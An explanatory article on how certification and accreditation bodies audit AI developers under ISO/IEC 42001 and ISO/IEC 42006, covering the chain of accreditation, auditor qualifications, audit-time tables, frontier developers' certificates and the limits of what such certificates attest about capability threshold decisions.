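# Accreditation and certification of bodies that audit or evaluate AI systems

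## What do certification and accreditation mean, and who checks whom?

Conformity assessment means checking whether something, such as an organisation, product, test or claim, meets stated requirements. Makers of toys, food and electrical goods have undergone it for decades, and companies that develop artificial intelligence now do too. Certification and accreditation are two forms of it. A certification body audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates to those that pass. An accreditation body checks certification bodies and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial for a stated task.

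A certificate can help most buyers of AI services tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Outside checks matter more for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers decide for themselves whether a new model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and outsiders have few ways to tell whether they decided correctly. Whether an approved auditor could assure outsiders of this depends on what each kind of approval covers.

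### How a check works

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides conformity assessment into steps. Someone sets requirements, usually in a standard. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then decides from that evidence whether the object meets the requirements and, if it does, issues a formal statement saying so, called an attestation. A test result alone is only evidence for that decision. Later checks, known as surveillance, keep the attestation up to date.

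ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for the field, classifies assessors by their relation to the thing being assessed (ISO, 2020). A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides it. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it; this group includes customers and regulators who protect consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Certification and accreditation are third-party by definition.

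Under the same vocabulary, a consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control still does first-party work. So an AI developer that pays an outside laboratory to run tests, and controls what the laboratory does, is carrying out a first-party assessment.

### One certificate, followed upward

In this example, a British AI developer called Tarn holds a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. A certification body called Hollis issued the certificate. Both companies are invented, but the bodies above them are real.

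Hollis's auditors compared Tarn's documented policies and procedures with the standard, then audited whether Tarn follows them. They will return to check again. With the certificate, Hollis attests that Tarn's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope, which may cover only part of what Tarn does. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, takes no part in certification and does not let certified companies use its logo.

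UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited Hollis. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* quotes the current definition, under which accreditation demonstrates a body's "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific activities. The older definition, which Carnahan and Phelps give, mentions only competence. Accreditation bodies assess a certifier of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for management-system certifiers, and the AI-specific additions in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

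UKAS's attestation is about Hollis and is not a second opinion on Tarn. Japan's accreditation body for this field, ISMS-AC, likewise assesses certification bodies and does not certify organisations itself, according to its *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme*. In the Japanese scheme, separate bodies also certify the individual auditors.

UKAS's foreign counterparts check it. Every four years, according to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews its policies, procedures and services against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and spends at least a week on site. The last evaluation ended successfully in November 2024 and the next is due in November 2028. Accreditation bodies that pass sign a mutual recognition arrangement, and each signatory then accepts certificates issued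 under the others' accreditation as technically equivalent to those issued under its own. Under its rules, APAC, the regional group for Asia-Pacific, stops recognising a signatory's accreditation services when it suspends that signatory.

European co-operation for Accreditation, the regional group that oversees UKAS's evaluation, itself undergoes peer evaluation every four years, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*. The evaluation checks whether the group meets the requirements of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), the world association that replaced two older ones on 1 January 2026 and had 126 accreditation bodies as full members that month. No organisation oversees Global ACI, and at the top level accreditation bodies evaluate each other.

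Under ISO's vocabulary, an accreditation body's domestic authority can come from government, other public authorities, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner. UKAS has a memorandum of understanding with the British trade secretary that, among other things, authorises it to represent the country on international accreditation committees.

The chain of checks is weaker for AI. Peers recognise an accreditation body for particular main scopes and sub-scopes. IAF's *Scopes*, the final list from one of the two associations that Global ACI replaced, says certificates within a main scope are "equally reliable" because the certifiers all meet one standard, while those within a sub-scope are "equivalent" because the certified organisations do as well. The list has sub-scopes for quality, environmental and information-security management, but none for AI. ANAB's *International Recognition*,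 a mid-2026 page from a large American accreditation body, also lists information security but not AI, though such lists can be out of date. The Asia-Pacific group moved faster and had both ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006 on its list of endorsed documents by September 2025 (APAC, 2025). Outside that region, an AI certificate may therefore be recognised internationally because of how the accreditation body handles management systems in general, even though no foreign evaluator has checked how it handles AI.

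Hollis vouches for Tarn's management system, UKAS vouches for Hollis, and foreign evaluators vouch for UKAS, but none of them attests to anything about Tarn's model.

### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

A certification body, usually a private one, grants certification, which is voluntary by default. ISO notes that some industries make it a legal or contractual requirement. A certified organisation can lose its status through suspension or withdrawal. Suspension temporarily restricts all or part of the certificate's scope. The examples in NIST's *Suspension* include an organisation that no longer meets the requirements, a client that asks for suspension, and an issuer that has temporarily stopped doing that kind of work. Withdrawal is final. Electropedia's dictionary entry *withdrawal* (2013) defines it as cancellation of the statement of conformity. Unless a law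 or contract requires the certificate, the organisation can carry on with its business, so Tarn could still train and sell models.

Accreditation comes from an accreditation body, and by default it is voluntary too. Hollis could sell certificates to ISO/IEC 42001 without it. ISO advises buyers to check for accreditation but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Jose Costa, whose firm was the first in Canada to gain accreditation for AI management systems, warned against cheap unaccredited offers because nobody has independently checked the certifier's competence or impartiality (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). Costa has an obvious commercial interest, but the point holds. A certifier that loses accreditation loses that outside backing and the international recognition that depends on it, but it can still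 audit unless a regulator has made accreditation a condition. Regulators write accreditation into their rules often enough that NATA, an Australian accreditation body, explains how they can refer to the new global arrangement in its letter *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026).

Registration is the most ambiguous of the four terms. In North America it is a common name for management-system certification, according to the consultancy Advisera, and a 2004 NIST page uses the terms "quality system registration" and "registrar" in this sense. Registration can also mean just being entered on a list. For example, the Japanese bodies that certify AI auditors then register them. Whoever keeps the list grants the registration. Whether registration is compulsory, and how much removal matters, depend on whether a rule reserves work for those on the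 list. A reader who finds the word in a contract or bill has to check which sense applies.

A licence is legal permission from a government to do work that is forbidden without it. Carnahan and Phelps describe two American arrangements that come close, though neither is called a licence. Radio transmitters need certification from private bodies approved by the Federal Communications Commission, which must also re-examine products they have already certified and send the commission a yearly report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises and audits private laboratories that check the safety of workplace products. It requires them to comply with two of the international standards used in accreditation, and with policies of its own. A government licence and private accreditation can therefore rest on much the same technical requirements, but a government can legally bar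 an auditor from the work by withdrawing its licence.

### The standards for assessing bodies

Each kind of assessing body has its own standard, so "accredited" means little unless the reader knows which standard and task the accreditation covers. The table is based on descriptions from Carnahan and Phelps, ISO and European Accreditation.

| Standard | Body it applies to | What that body assesses |
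|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management-system certifiers | How an organisation runs part of its business, such as quality, security or AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Products, processes and services |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measurable characteristics of an item, by a set method |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Designs, products or installations, often with professional judgement |
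| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Claims, such as a company's reported greenhouse gas emissions |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | The competence of individuals |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The competence and impartiality of all the bodies above |

The table omits ISO/IEC 42006 because it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and cannot stand alone. AI certification therefore belongs in the first row. A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 would examine something different, even for the same developer.

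### Capability threshold decisions

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do once a model has them. A capability threshold decision is a developer's finding on whether a model has reached a level of dangerous capability that requires extra safeguards.

For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Novices are people with only a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards before deploying such a model. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web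 and carries out tasks for its user, as High. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help.

Wrongly finding that a model is above the threshold wastes some money and causes some inconvenience, but a model wrongly found to be below it is released without the safeguards. Findings that a model is below the threshold therefore need outside scrutiny the most.

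Such a finding is valid only if the evidence supports the conclusion for the use the developer makes of it. Suppose Tarn gives its model 200 questions about laboratory work, the model does badly, and Tarn concludes that the model cannot help a novice build a weapon. The score may be accurate and the conclusion still unsupported. The questions may have little to do with where novices get stuck. Tarn's testers may have put too little effort into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to get a model's best performance. Or the users may have search tools that the test left out. Validity here refers to the step from score to conclusion, which is different from the everyday sense in which a certificate is "valid" until it expires.

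ISO's vocabulary also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim is truthful, and applies to past events or results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, and can apply to the future. Someone could verify the claim "The model answered 31 per cent of the questions correctly on 3 March", but "The model will not give novices meaningful help after release" is a prediction, so under these definitions it could at most be confirmed as plausible.

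### Three questions about a decision

An outsider can review Tarn's finding through a compliance audit, which checks whether Tarn followed its own procedure. The auditor checks whether Tarn ran the tests it promised in its framework, at the promised time, and whether the right people signed the result. The evidence is mostly records and interviews.

A separate adequacy assessment judges whether the procedure is good enough, by examining the framework and its safeguards themselves. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that is meant to be electrically safe. A standard that covers only the cord and ignores the heating element will not achieve this, even if the manufacturer complies fully. A framework that tests a model's knowledge of biology but never tests the model with tools could have the same defect.

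The conclusion that this model is below the threshold may still be true or false. Good procedure makes a true conclusion more likely but does not guarantee it, and a careless developer can be right by luck. Validity matters so much because nobody can directly observe before release whether the conclusion is true, so an assessor can only judge how strong the evidence for it is.

ISO defines an audit as a check against requirements set in advance. This works very well for the question of whether a developer followed its procedures, because the developer's framework supplies the requirements. For the other two questions, somebody would first have to specify what an adequate framework contains and how much evidence is enough to call a model safe.

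## What does an AI management system certificate cover?

What Tarn's certificate covers depends on what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence wrote the first edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). India adopted the text without deviations in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and Slovenia published it as a European standard in SIST's *Information technology* (2026). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products and services, so a bank with one chatbot and a company that trains frontier models work to the same requirements.

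### From policy to management review

Tarn began by deciding which parts of its business the management system would include. Under the standard, the organisation makes this choice, but it must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties. If the system covers only one division, "top management" means the people who run that division. The head of a cloud business can then be responsible for top management's duties under the standard, even if someone else runs the company's model research.

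Tarn's top management then set an AI policy, with commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the system. Tarn also had to set risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard contains no such criteria, so Tarn decides how much risk is acceptable.

In the risk assessment, Tarn identifies risks, works out the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. It must design the process so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". It repeats the assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Designated managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk.

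A separate impact assessment covers people outside the company. Tarn must determine how its system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and must take the results into account in the risk assessment. The danger that a novice might use Tarn's model to make a weapon fits most naturally in this part of the standard. The accompanying guidance advises organisations to analyse how people could misuse AI systems, but its examples come from areas such as loans, elections, criminal justice and self-driving cars. National security appears in a list of possible societal impacts, with no further explanation.

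Tarn also sets objectives, measurable if practicable, and decides who will pursue them, by when, and how to evaluate the results. It runs internal audits at planned intervals, and top management reviews the whole system. When Tarn finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement it has not fulfilled, it must correct the problem and consider whether to remove the cause.

Internal audits must check the management system against the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's. If Tarn wrote its safety framework into the management system, skipping a promised test would be a nonconformity, and its internal auditors ought to find it. But the standard does not require a developer to have a safety framework, or to include an existing one in the management system.

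### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

The standard defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Annex A lists 38 controls, based on a count of the entries in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| Area | Controls | Example of what a control requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
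| Resources | 5 | Document the computing resources a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and document potential societal impacts |
| System life cycle | 9 | Document a deployment plan |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep use in line with the intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities between the parties |

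None of the 38 mentions capability thresholds, elicitation or frontier models.

An organisation does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. Tarn first decides how to treat each risk and which controls the treatment needs. It must then compare its choices with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and it adds any controls it needs that the annex lacks. Google Cloud's compliance page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, likewise describes the standard as not mandating specific AI controls.

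Tarn records the outcome in its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify leaving out a control because its risk assessment found no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. A firm that only uses other companies' AI might exclude the controls on acquiring training data for either reason. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, but an organisation may change or replace that guidance without justifying it in the statement.

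Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and apply different controls. Tarn could add a control requiring an outside team to spend four weeks trying to elicit dangerous capabilities before each release, while a competitor could have no such control. A customer would need to see both companies' statements of applicability to notice the difference. The standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion to keep the details private.

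### The provisions closest to model testing

Clause 9.1, on monitoring and measurement, requires an organisation to decide what to measure, when to measure it and when to analyse the results. The organisation must also determine "the methods for monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation, as applicable, to ensure valid results", and keep documents as evidence of what it found.

This clause belongs to a common structure that ISO/IEC 42001 shares with management standards for quality, safety, security and privacy. A bakery with a quality certificate works under nearly the same wording, so the clause is not a specific requirement for valid capability tests, although it sounds close to one.

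The clause can still apply to tests of a model, because the standard defines performance to include the results of both managing and using AI systems. But the organisation chooses what to measure. Tarn could track how many employees complete their AI training and how quickly its staff resolve incidents. If it chose to measure its model's knowledge of biology, it would have to determine a method that ensures valid results, and an auditor could ask how it had done so. The standard would give the auditor little help in judging the answer, because "valid" is not among its 26 definitions and clause 9.1 sets no test for it.

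Control A.6.2.4 in Annex A covers verification and validation, which here mean checks on an AI system, not on claims. The organisation must "define and document verification and validation measures" for the system and "specify criteria for their use". The organisation chooses the tests, the pass mark and how much effort to put into testing.

The guidance in Annex B is more specific. It covers testing methods, release criteria and the choice of test data, including how well the data represent the intended domain of use. It recommends planning how to evaluate the system for risks to individuals and societies, then evaluating the system against the organisation's documented criteria. If the system falls short, the organisation should reconsider the intended use or the performance requirements, or manage the deficiencies.

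Most of this guidance suits a system meant to perform a task well. It refers to acceptable error rates and a minimum performance level, and cites blurred images and background noise as reasons a system might miss its target. In a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, the developer needs to find the most a model can do at a task nobody intends it to perform. A low score is reassuring, so a tester who makes too little effort will produce the result the developer hopes for. The guidance on this control does not mention elicitation, though a developer could write it into its own measures.

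The next control, A.6.2.5, requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Tarn could make a capability threshold decision, signed by a named manager, one of those requirements, but Tarn would again decide what is appropriate.

### Which frontier developers hold a certificate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all report holding ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists security and privacy audits of its products but none for AI management. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certifications, but not ISO/IEC 42001. Companies publish such lists partly to win customers, so OpenAI would probably list the certificate if it held one.

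Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Google Cloud followed in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and Microsoft had one for its office assistant by March (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft has also obtained a certificate for models it offers through its Azure cloud and for a security product.

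Schellman, the first body ANAB accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, issued Anthropic's and AWS's certificates. Mastermind issued Microsoft's, under accreditation from the International Accreditation Service (IAS), another American accreditation body. Microsoft's announcement for Azure mistakenly calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", but ISO does not accredit anyone. Google describes its certificate as accredited but does not name the certifier in its announcement or on its compliance page. It refers readers to IAF CertSearch, a public database of certificates.

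| Developer | Certifier | Accreditation body | What the developer's public description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman | ANAB | Its AI management system; no list of models or activities |
| Amazon (AWS) | Schellman | ANAB | The AI management process for listed services, at first Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe |
| Google | Not named | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
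| Microsoft (Azure) | Mastermind | IAS | Azure AI Foundry Models, including Azure OpenAI models, and Security Copilot |
| Microsoft (365) | Mastermind | IAS | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| OpenAI | None listed | None listed | None listed |

None of these descriptions lists capability evaluations or the developer's safety framework as part of the certified scope. Anthropic's announcement comes closest, but it mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public safety framework, only among the existing work on which the certification builds. Anthropic's help page lists the certificate among credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface. The Cloud Security Alliance's public register entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives the standard and the date but not the scope.

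The exact scope is given on the certificate, and ISO/IEC 42006 governs what the certificate must contain. Anthropic offers its certificate through its Trust Center, while Microsoft and AWS provide theirs through customer portals. These certificates could define the scope in more detail and include work that the public descriptions leave out.

Google, Microsoft and AWS describe the scope of their certificates mostly by listing products. These lists do not show whether the management system covers work done before a product exists, such as training a model and testing it for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* refers to the continuous development of its Copilot products as well as their operation, so a product scope can include work that precedes the finished service, but it is unclear how early that work can begin. Google's description does not mention Google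 DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models.

Microsoft's Azure certificate could easily confuse a buyer. It covers OpenAI models that Microsoft offers to its own customers, although OpenAI lists no AI management certificate of its own. The auditors examined Microsoft's management system. OpenAI makes its own threshold decisions, and Microsoft's certificate does not certify OpenAI's management system. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, likewise warns that using AWS services does not automatically make a customer certified.

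### What developers tell customers about their certificates

AWS makes the fairly modest claim that its certificate shows an independent party has validated the steps AWS takes to manage AI risks and opportunities. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* presents the company's certifications as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". A reader could easily take that phrase to include the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic's public descriptions of the certificate do not put the policy in its scope. *Voluntary commitments* lists pre-deployment testing separately from the certifications.

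Manfra went further, writing that Google's certification gives customers more assurance that its AI services meet industry standards for "quality, safety, and ethical considerations". The certificate only weakly supports this claim, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum level of safety for a service.

Certifiers can be more cautious than their clients about what a certificate shows. EY CertifyPoint certified Google Cloud's quality management under a different ISO standard. It states on the certificate that the document is not meant to give any assurance about the organisation's performance, because an assessment based on samples has inherent limits.

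## What does ISO/IEC 42006 require of the bodies that issue these certificates?

The value of a certificate like Tarn's depends partly on the auditors' work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, its supplement for AI, govern that work. The supplement adds nothing to the general standard on some points, including how auditors gather evidence and how the certifier reaches its decision.

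ISO sells the full text of ISO/IEC 42006. In April 2026, India's accreditation board (NABCB) issued a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, that reproduces most of the clauses in ISO/IEC 42006 next to those of the general standard. The checklist omits the annexes, but JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a draft Japanese national standard with the same technical content as ISO/IEC 42006, includes them.

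### Independence and liability

Tarn pays Hollis for the audit, so Hollis has a financial reason to please Tarn. The general standard deals with this mainly by separating certification from advice. A certifier may not offer management-system consultancy (clause 5.2.5) or do internal audits for clients it certifies (5.2.6). If one of its auditors has advised a client, the recognised remedy is to keep that person off the client's audits for at least two years (5.2.10). The certifier must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality (5.3.2). Neither standard caps the share of a certifier's income that may come from one client.

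ISO/IEC 42006 specifies how the ban on advice applies to AI. A certifier may not provide its ISO/IEC 42001 clients with consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, so it cannot serve as a client's external data protection officer (5.2.2.1). It also may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments (5.2.2.3). It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and it may review a client in advance to set the scope of the audit and check whether the client is ready (5.2.2.2).

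The ban covers specific advice about AI systems as well as management systems. Suppose a Hollis auditor thinks Tarn's biology tests are too easy. If the tests breach a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. If they don't, the auditor may mention an opportunity for improvement but may not tell Tarn which tests to run instead. This stops Hollis from auditing its own advice a year later, but it also prevents an auditor who knows a lot about testing from sharing much of that knowledge with the client.

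The general standard requires only adequate arrangements to cover liabilities, such as insurance or reserves (5.3.1). ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier to have an insurance policy or an equivalent mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss in proportion to its clients' turnover (5.3.2). The clause gives no ratio. For a certifier whose clients include Amazon or Microsoft, even a tiny proportion of turnover would be a huge sum, so the amount of cover depends largely on what the certifier and its accreditation body agree is appropriate. A note to the clause excludes product liability, such as Tarn's liability for harm that its model causes. The insurance is for damage that arises when organisational obligations are breached because of non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification.

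### Who may audit

The general standard leaves each certifier to set its own criteria for competence and to check its staff against them (7.1.2 and 7.1.3). ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors of AI management systems (7.2.2.2). Each auditor needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI
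- 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits and audit management
- ten audit days or three management-system audits in the last five years, gained under a more experienced auditor
- current knowledge of AI systems and auditing, kept up through further training and audits.

The clause is unclear about whether the four years can include the year of AI experience. The earlier audits can be quality or information security audits, but they must include at least one initial or recertification audit and one surveillance audit. Someone who has worked in IT for several years, spent one of them on a retailer's recommendation software, and taken part in a few information security audits could therefore qualify after about three days of training. The list does not require experience of training or testing a large AI model.

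Clause 7.1.3 separates what each member of the audit team must know from what the team can cover between them. The table lists the main items.

| Every auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and other documents used in the certification | All the Annex A controls and how to implement them |
| General AI concepts and the AI system life cycle | Risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias |
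| How organisations manage and govern AI | Algorithms, data science and methods such as machine learning |
| The terms, technologies and risks of the client's sector | Software development and the industry's codes on trustworthy AI |
| The principles of auditing | Technical aspects of the activity under audit |

The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the client's management system.

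Few people understand machine learning, AI law and auditing equally well, so it is sensible for a team to divide the knowledge among its members, but this can leave it relying on one person for everything technical. The certifier has to define what its team needs to know about each technical area in the client's scope (7.1.2). The examples include fields such as computer vision and language processing, and applications such as healthcare and fraud detection. They don't include testing for dangerous capabilities, though Hollis ought to set criteria for it if Tarn's scope included that work.

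Clause 7.2.2.3 requires more experience of a team leader, who must have actively participated in every stage of at least three management-system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three audits to ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met this condition at first because, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes, this certification market is new. The standard therefore lets three information-security audits to ISO/IEC 27001 count instead during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication. In JSA's version the two years start in 2026, so the period can last until the end of 2027. Until then, a person can meet the experience rule for leading an AI management-system audit without ever having taken part in one.

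ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter than the general standard on outsourcing. For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, certifiers may not use the general standard's outsourcing arrangements (7.5). They can still engage outside auditors and technical experts under individual contracts, which do not count as outsourcing (7.3). Hollis could bring in a biosecurity specialist employed by an evaluation laboratory, but it could not hand part of the audit to the laboratory. The specialist could advise the team but not act as an auditor, and an auditor would have to accompany them (9.2.2.2.2).

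### Scope and role

The certified organisation can be a single department, according to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. ISO/IEC 42006 puts some limits on how narrow a client can make the scope. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them (9.1.3). It must also ensure that the client's risk assessment covers interfaces with services and activities that are partly outside the scope (9.2.1.3). If Tarn wanted to certify only its product division, Hollis should therefore ask how that division depends on the researchers who train and test the models. Hollis would still have to judge which processes are significant.

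*ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, recommends that a scope statement name the organisation's role, its activities, the boundaries of its AI use and the statement of applicability. One sample statement limits the scope to a specific project team's development of one AI platform, and explains what the platform does and who uses it. An outsider could learn much more from that than from a list of product names.

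The certifier also has to identify the client's role (9.1.2), which affects the length of the audit. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. A provider supplies such products or services, and a user uses them. Tarn develops models and sells access to them, so it is both a producer and a provider.

### How long the audit takes

The general standard requires a certifier to have a documented procedure for working out audit time (9.1.4.1). It lists factors to consider, such as the client's size and complexity, but lets the certifier set the numbers. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 gives numbers, in eight-hour auditor days.

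The audit time calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. In JSA's version, contract workers count if they work under the management system's requirements, but external service providers do not. The audit firm Sensiba, which publishes an English version of the table for up to 175 people, advises companies to include third-party vendors. A company near the edge of a band in the table could get a different audit time depending on whether it counts vendors.

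The figures below are a selection from JSA's table, which continues to 10,700 people. Sensiba's figures agree with it wherever the two overlap.

| People in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 86–125 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 126–175 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| 176–275 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 876–1,175 | 18.5 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
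| 4,351–5,450 | 25.0 | 16.5 | 33.5 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Suppose Tarn has 150 people in scope. A producer of that size needs 13 auditor days. The table gives 17.5 days for a client of that size with several roles, about a third more. Audit time rises much more slowly than headcount. A client with 10,700 people in scope gets less than six times as much as a client with ten.

One column is for developers and providers in Sensiba's version but for providers alone in JSA's. ISOQAR classifies a developer as a kind of producer. A company with 150 people that only develops AI would get 9 days under Sensiba's heading and 13 as a producer.

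The certifier starts with the figure from the table and must adjust it for five factors: the number of regulatory frameworks that apply, the number of AI systems, how many of those are high-risk or sensitive, the number of third-party contracts, and the number of controls in the statement of applicability. Annex B illustrates two optional ways to do this.

The first method adds days for each factor:

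- 1 day for each additional regulatory framework
- 1 to 2 days for each AI system beyond the fifth, and 0.5 to 1 day for each additional type of system
- 0.5 to 2 days for each high-risk system or additional sensitive one
- 0.1 day for each third-party contract beyond the fifth, up to 2 days
- 0.1 day for each control beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, up to 2 days.

One worked example is a producer with 125 people, one AI system used in cars, two regulatory frameworks and two extra controls. Its audit takes 12 + 1 + 0.2 = 13.2 days. Suppose Tarn comes under British and EU rules, has three similar models, one of which counts as high-risk, holds four third-party contracts and has added three controls of its own. Its audit would take 17.5 + 1 + 0.3 days, plus 0.5 to 2 days for the high-risk model, for a total of 19.3 to 20.8 days.

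In the second method, the certifier grades the client from 1 to 3 in five categories and uses the grades to change the audit time by a percentage. *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, a draft form from the Irish certifier NSAI, lists the categories, and NSAI tells prospective clients that it applies percentage modifiers. Suppose Hollis gives Tarn a 2 for working in a regulated sector and a 3 for its extra controls, a business total of 5. For the AI systems, it gives a 1 because they are few for a company of Tarn's size, a 3 for high-risk use and a 2 for some dependence on suppliers, a total of 6. Those totals would increase the audit time by 10 to 50 per cent, to between about 19 and 26 days.

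The result is sensitive to these judgements. If Hollis decided that Tarn works in an unregulated sector, the business total would drop to 4 and the method would add no time, leaving 17.5 days. General-purpose models are also hard to grade because they have no single purpose, while the examples of high-risk or sensitive purposes are health, safety-critical uses and effects on personal rights. In JSA's version, the final adjusted figure is a minimum, and the certifier must record its reasons for departing from it.

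Examining the client on site, whether physically or remotely, should normally take up at least 70 per cent of this time, with the rest going to planning and report writing. That proportion comes from experience with information-security audits. With 17.5 days, Tarn would get at least 12.25 auditor days of examination, or about four working days from a team of three. The 17.5 days don't include travel or any time needed to evaluate how Tarn corrects nonconformities (9.1.4.2).

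The standards are not fully consistent on whether technical experts' time counts towards the duration of an audit. The general standard excludes it (9.1.4.4), but ISO/IEC 42006 relates the times in its table to the audit team "and potential technical experts on site" (9.1.4.2). If a certifier reads this as including experts' time in the total, each day given to a biosecurity specialist leaves one day less for the auditors.

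### Access to confidential material

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any information as confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data, or records about the design and effectiveness of controls (8.4.2). This requirement is specific to ISO/IEC 42006. NSAI asks clients to declare the same kinds of material on its form, along with security logs.

The certifier then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without the withheld material. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client arranges suitable access. The certifier and client must also agree on safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

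The clause therefore does not give auditors a right to see source code. Hollis could reasonably conclude that it can audit Tarn's training policy without reading any code. It would be harder to defend doing without the records of the tests that Tarn uses to approve a release. A customer may never find out what Hollis agreed not to see, because certificates are not required to list withheld material.

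### The two stages

Under the general standard, an initial audit has two stages (9.3.1.1). In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mostly from documents. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to gain a sufficient understanding of the client's risk assessment, AI policy and information-security policy, and to record the results in a written report (9.3.2.1). The general standard does not require a full report after stage 1.

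LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for clients, states that a stage 1 visit usually lasts two days. LRQA does not confirm stage 2 until someone has independently reviewed the stage 1 results. ISO/IEC 42006 mentions such a review only as one way to reduce risk. The standard requires the certifier to review the report and check that the stage 2 team is competent, but the auditor who led stage 1 can make that check if qualified.

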